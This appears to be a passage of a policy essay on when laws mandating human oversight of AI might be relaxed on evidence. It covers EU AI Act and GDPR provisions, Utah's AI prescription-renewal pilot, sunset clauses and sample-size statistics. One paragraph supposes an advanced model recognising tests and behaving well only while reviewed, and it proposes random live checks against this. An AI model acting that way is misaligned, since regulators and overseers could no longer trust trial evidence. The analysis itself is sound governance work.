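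The Act's review duties favour wider coverage. According to the European Commission's *Article 112*, the Commission must check every year whether the list needs amending in either direction. But in a fuller report due by August 2028, it must consider only whether to extend the list's areas or add new ones. By August 2029, it must also carry out a general review and propose amendments to the Act "where appropriate". Article 14 will by then have applied to the listed uses for 20 months.

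### Trials under the AI Act

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which a system may operate under adapted or suspended rules. Every member state must have at least one for AI by 2 August 2027, a year later than planned. The Act does not suspend Article 14 inside a sandbox, but it protects companies from fines if they follow the agreed plan in good faith. They must still pay for any damage they cause.

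When the trial ends, the authority writes an exit report, which can speed up the product's approval. The report becomes public only if both sides agree. The authority must also report on its sandbox every year and may recommend changes to the Act, so a successful trial could eventually influence the law.

Companies can also test high-risk systems on real people outside a sandbox. The participants must usually give informed consent, qualified people must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the results. A test may last up to six months and be extended once for up to six more. A company can therefore learn how a system performs when people don't approve each decision, but not how it performs without any oversight. The time limit also rules out some useful evidence, since most borrowers who will eventually default on a five-year loan won't have done so within a year.

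### A national law under the GDPR

Article 22's exception for decisions that a national law authorises is the easiest way to relax human oversight when evidence supports it, because only one parliament has to agree.

Germany has used the exception in Article 22 of the GDPR for insurance claims. Its Federal Data Protection Act lets insurers decide claims by software if they grant the request in full. They may also do so when applying binding fee schedules for medical treatment, but must then offer human intervention if they refuse any part of the claim. The German parliament relaxed the rule for a narrow type of decision in which mistakes are fairly easy to spot. It did not require proof of accuracy, but nothing in Article 22 would stop another parliament from requiring it.

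In the example of the agency whose software gets 2% of disability claims wrong while its officials get 8% wrong, a national law could let the software decide alone as long as independent auditors found its error rate below, say, 3%. Because the claims contain health data, the law would also have to serve a substantial public interest. On the CJEU's reading, it would have to let refused claimants reach an official. From 2 August 2030 at the latest, the AI Act would still require the agency to have staff who could monitor and stop the software.

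### Sunsets, experiments, reviews and permits

Legislators who expect the evidence to change can choose among several drafting tools, which differ mainly in what happens if nobody acts after the law passes.

| Tool | If nobody acts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause on the mandate | The mandate ends | It can end through deadlock, without evidence |
| Sunset clause on an exemption | The full mandate returns | Companies must keep or rehire reviewers |
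| Experimental law | The trial ends and the ordinary rule applies | It treats similar people differently |
| Review duty | The mandate continues | Nobody has to act on the findings |
| Staged permit | The company stays at its present stage | The regulator may rely on the company's data |

Sunset clauses have a mixed record. Between 1976 and 1981, 36 American states passed laws under which public agencies would expire unless legislators renewed them. Richard Kearney's 1990 survey found that about a third of those states had repealed or suspended their laws, partly because the reviews took so much time and money. Texas kept its version and has abolished dozens of agencies, though most survive their reviews.

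The US Congress has made some temporary laws permanent and let others expire. In 2001 it attached an expiry date to 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. It repeatedly extended the other two, which lapsed in 2020 when the House, the Senate and the president failed to agree. A federal ban on certain assault weapons expired in 2004 after ten years, although researchers working for the government thought it was too early to judge its effects.

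So legislators do not always renew laws out of habit, but an expiry date seldom makes evidence decisive. It mostly changes which side needs a majority. If Article 14 had a sunset clause, 13 governments could end the human oversight requirement by refusing to renew it, even if the evidence for oversight had become stronger.

Experimental legislation applies a different rule to some people for a limited time to learn from the result. Finland passed such a law to give 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people a basic income in 2017 and 2018. A similar law could send a random sample of benefit claims to software and the rest to officials, which would produce better evidence than letting offices volunteer. Some claimants would object to being assigned at random, but the agency could recheck every refusal in the trial and pay arrears where the software was wrong. Good evidence would still not oblige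 anyone to act. Finland's government had already decided not to extend its experiment when the results came out.

Requiring periodic reviews is the weakest tool for relaxing oversight based on evidence. The Commission reviewed the GDPR in 2020 and 2024 without proposing to loosen Article 22, then proposed loosening it in 2025 as part of a drive to cut costs. The yearly review of Directive 3000.09 may matter more, because the department that reviews the directive can also rewrite it.

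Staged permits, like California's for driverless cars, fit the problem best. A company gets more freedom only after meeting the conditions of its current stage, and the evidence comes from the same setting where it wants that freedom.

### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is trying a staged permit in medicine. The Utah Office of AI Policy, created in 2024, can set aside a state rule for one company for a limited time. The head of the agency that enforces the rule must also agree, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The office says it makes these agreements mainly to gather evidence on whether a rule should change.

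Utah's first medical agreement was with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The AI can renew prescriptions for 192 drugs, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), but it may not start a treatment, change a dose or renew controlled substances. State and federal law do not normally allow software to renew prescriptions. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Utah waived its own requirements and that the federal drug regulator, the FDA, signalled that it would not intervene.

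Physician review decreases over three phases. In the first, a doctor checks every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. In the second, the AI sends renewals directly, and doctors check decisions afterwards. The third has only random checks. According to a summary by Healthesystems, the original plan for phase two was to review every decision for the next 1,000 patients. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* later reported that the company would check 10% of cases. If both accounts are right, the plan for phase two became less strict before the phase began.

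The requirement for leaving phase one became stricter. The AI originally needed 250 prescriptions in total, but it now needs 250 within each group of medicines, and the office has to approve the move. The office also removed two drugs from the list. A company that misses a benchmark does not advance, however long it has been in the programme.

Fierce Healthcare reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second doctor reviewed the cases where the first disagreed, and agreement rose to 97% when approval by either doctor was counted. The AI declined to renew in the other 28% of cases and passed them to doctors, who thought it had been too cautious in 31% of those cases.

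The 97% figure probably overstates how often doctors agreed with the AI. Only cases that the first doctor had questioned seem to have gone to a second, so the second opinion could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. A fairer check would also send the second doctor a sample of the renewals that the first had approved. Doctronic's own doctors reviewed the cases, and if they saw the AI's recommendation first, automation bias may have raised the rate further. The state has since started an independent review.

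About three months into the trial, Utah had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers had found possible ways to manipulate the system, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary patients unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. These results justify continuing the trial, but they are too limited to justify a permanent change in the law.

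Doctors objected to how the pilot began. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that members of the state's medical licensing board learned of it from the news, and that 11 of them called in March for a halt. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that the agreement was a controlled test and that a physician was still reviewing every refill. The board and the office then set up a joint working group. The American College of Physicians raised a more basic concern, that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. Agreement rates will not show these missed chances if the reviewing doctor sees only what the AI collected. Tracking patients' health over the following year would be a better test.

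Even in the later phases, every renewal is issued under a doctor's name. That doctor may never have seen the request, so the arrangement is fair only if the doctor helped set the rules the AI follows and can suspend it.

The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) limits the waiver to 12 months, though the office may grant up to two one-year extensions. Either the office or the company can end the waiver at any time for any reason, and the ordinary rule returns whenever it stops. Doctronic's first term was due to end in October 2026. In the summer of 2026 the pilot was still in its first phase, and Utah had by then learned a good deal about how often doctors agree with the AI but nothing about how patients fare without doctors.

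### A priority that Anthropic describes as temporary

Few statutes state that they are provisional. By contrast, the constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, which describes how the company wants its model to think and behave, presents human oversight as a priority for the current period of AI development. It gives very high priority to not undermining that oversight. Anthropic says this is because training is imperfect and people cannot yet verify whether a model's values and judgment are good enough to trust. It says it aims to give Claude more autonomy as trust grows.

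Legislators could follow Anthropic's constitution in recording which reasons for a rule are temporary. If a recital to Article 14 stated that the duty rests partly on the difficulty of testing AI, companies could later cite better tests as grounds for relaxing it, and its defenders would have to explain what other reasons remained. But the constitution is a poor model for the rest of a statute, because it sets no date or measurable threshold and Anthropic can rewrite it at any time. Anthropic also profits from more capable and independent models, so outsiders would have good reason to want someone else to judge when trust has grown enough.

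### How many cases it takes

Suppose a hospital wants to show that prescribing software makes a dangerous mistake less than once in 10,000 cases. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no such mistake in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually find the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, which is very close to 3/*n*. If 30,000 cases pass without a dangerous mistake, the hospital can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3 in 30,000, or 1 in 10,000. If one mistake occurs, the hospital needs about 47,400 cases in total to support the same claim.

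Utah's threshold looks small by this standard. If doctors find no dangerous renewal among the first 250 in a group of medicines, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%. That may be acceptable for entering a phase in which doctors still check some decisions afterwards, but would not be enough to justify ending the checks.

When people also make mistakes, the question is whether the software is at least about as good. Suppose officials get 2% of decisions wrong, and a legislature will accept software whose error rate is at most half a percentage point higher. In a trial, officials would decide one group of cases and software the other. The legislature wants no more than a 5% chance of passing software that is half a point worse, and an 80% chance of passing software that is exactly as good as the officials. The number of cases needed in each group is

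(1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 0.005² ≈ 9,700.

The first two numbers come from the 5% and 80% requirements, and the last is the half-point margin. The answer depends heavily on that margin and on how good the software really is.

| Claim to establish | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| Dangerous mistakes below 1 in 1,000, none seen | 3,000 |
| Dangerous mistakes below 1 in 10,000, none seen | 30,000 |
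| At most 0.5 points worse than officials, if equally good | 9,700 in each group |
| At most 0.25 points worse than officials, if equally good | 38,800 in each group |
| At most 0.5 points worse than officials, if the software's true rate is 1.5% | 2,100 in each group |

An agency that decides 100,000 claims a year could supply 19,400 cases in about ten weeks. Finding out which decisions were wrong is harder. If experts took half an hour to recheck each case, they would need 9,700 hours, which is about a year's work for six people. A national agency could afford that, but a small town could not.

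The legislature would have to choose how large the margin should be, because statistics cannot determine that. With 100,000 decisions a year, a margin of half a percentage point would allow 500 additional mistakes annually. A legislature might accept them if the software also cut waiting times by months, or it might refuse any.

### What a clean record can miss

These calculations assume that past cases are a guide to future ones and that mistakes occur independently. Software mistakes often aren't independent, because one fault can affect every case at once. The hospital in the earlier example, which faces a faulty update once in ten years, handles 100,000 prescriptions a year, so it would collect 30,000 clean cases in about 110 days. But to show with the same confidence that such faults happen on fewer than 1 day in 3,650, it would need about 11,000 clean days, or 30 years. Legislatures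 are unlikely to wait that long, so a clean trial is not a good reason to dismiss the supervisor who can switch the software off.

Updates cause a second problem. If the developer replaces the model every three months, the hospital gets only 25,000 cases from each version and never reaches 30,000. The law could require the hospital to keep a tested version for longer, but that might delay improvements and security fixes. It would be more practical to run each new version on thousands of stored cases and count earlier results only in part. Doctronic's co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That would be reasonable if the AI has been too cautious, but the first five months' results would no longer describe the system in use.

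Conditions change too. For example, a prescribing system may not account for a safety warning issued last week. A permit can partly address this by listing the conditions under which the evidence holds and requiring human review outside them.

The most troubling possibility is that an advanced general-purpose model will recognise a test and behave better during it. Regulators can reduce this problem by checking live cases at random, so that the model cannot tell which ones they will check. But a model might also behave well only while people review its work, and a trial that keeps the reviewers could not detect this. Random checks would therefore have to continue after the law relaxes oversight.

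### Who produces the evidence

Critics may fear that basing the law on evidence will favour whoever pays for the research. A company that would save millions by dismissing reviewers has a strong reason to fund trials, but nobody has a similar reason to fund a trial of whether oversight should be stricter. The company can also choose favourable cases, stop testing after a good month or publish only the successes.

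Utah's experience partly supports this fear. Fostering innovation is one of the AI office's three official objectives. When The Philadelphia Inquirer described the renewal programme in July, five AI specialists oversaw it, none of them doctors. The office may also be embarrassed if a pilot it publicly launched fails. But it publishes its agreements, says it audits the companies' key figures, and now requires outside evaluators to vet new proposals. The threshold for leaving phase one also rose, which would be unlikely if the company were dictating terms.

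The best protection is for the regulator to set the margin, the number of cases and the stopping date before the trial begins. It should also choose the cases at random, pay independent experts from a fee charged to all applicants, and publish the results whichever way they turn out. Industry would still influence which questions governments ask, but it already does, and the data protection reforms did not make companies produce any evidence.

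### Getting the rule back

A relaxation may be harder to reverse than to grant. A government would have to train new reviewers and would face resistance from companies that had set their prices based on the savings. If the EU removed exam marking from the high-risk list, the Commission could later restore it by delegated act, subject to objections. If Parliament and Council deleted Article 14, both would have to agree to bring it back.

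Putting the expiry date on the exemption avoids much of this. The mandate stays in the statute, the exemption lasts for perhaps three years, and the full duty returns unless the regulator renews the exemption based on new evidence. The regulator should also be able to suspend the exemption immediately. Companies would complain that they cannot plan around a permission that may disappear, but a fixed term and published renewal criteria would partly address this.

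The regulator also has to notice when something has gone wrong. Suppose the benefits agency lets software with a 2% error rate decide 100,000 claims a year, and officials recheck 2,000 of them at random. They would expect to find about 40 mistakes. If finding 51 or more triggers a return to human decisions, there will be a false alarm about one year in 20. The check would almost certainly catch a doubling of the error rate, but it would miss a rise to 2.5% about half the time.

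At half an hour per claim, this check takes 1,000 hours a year, compared with 50,000 for reviewing every claim. It also keeps a few officials in practice, and they could train others if full review had to become mandatory again.
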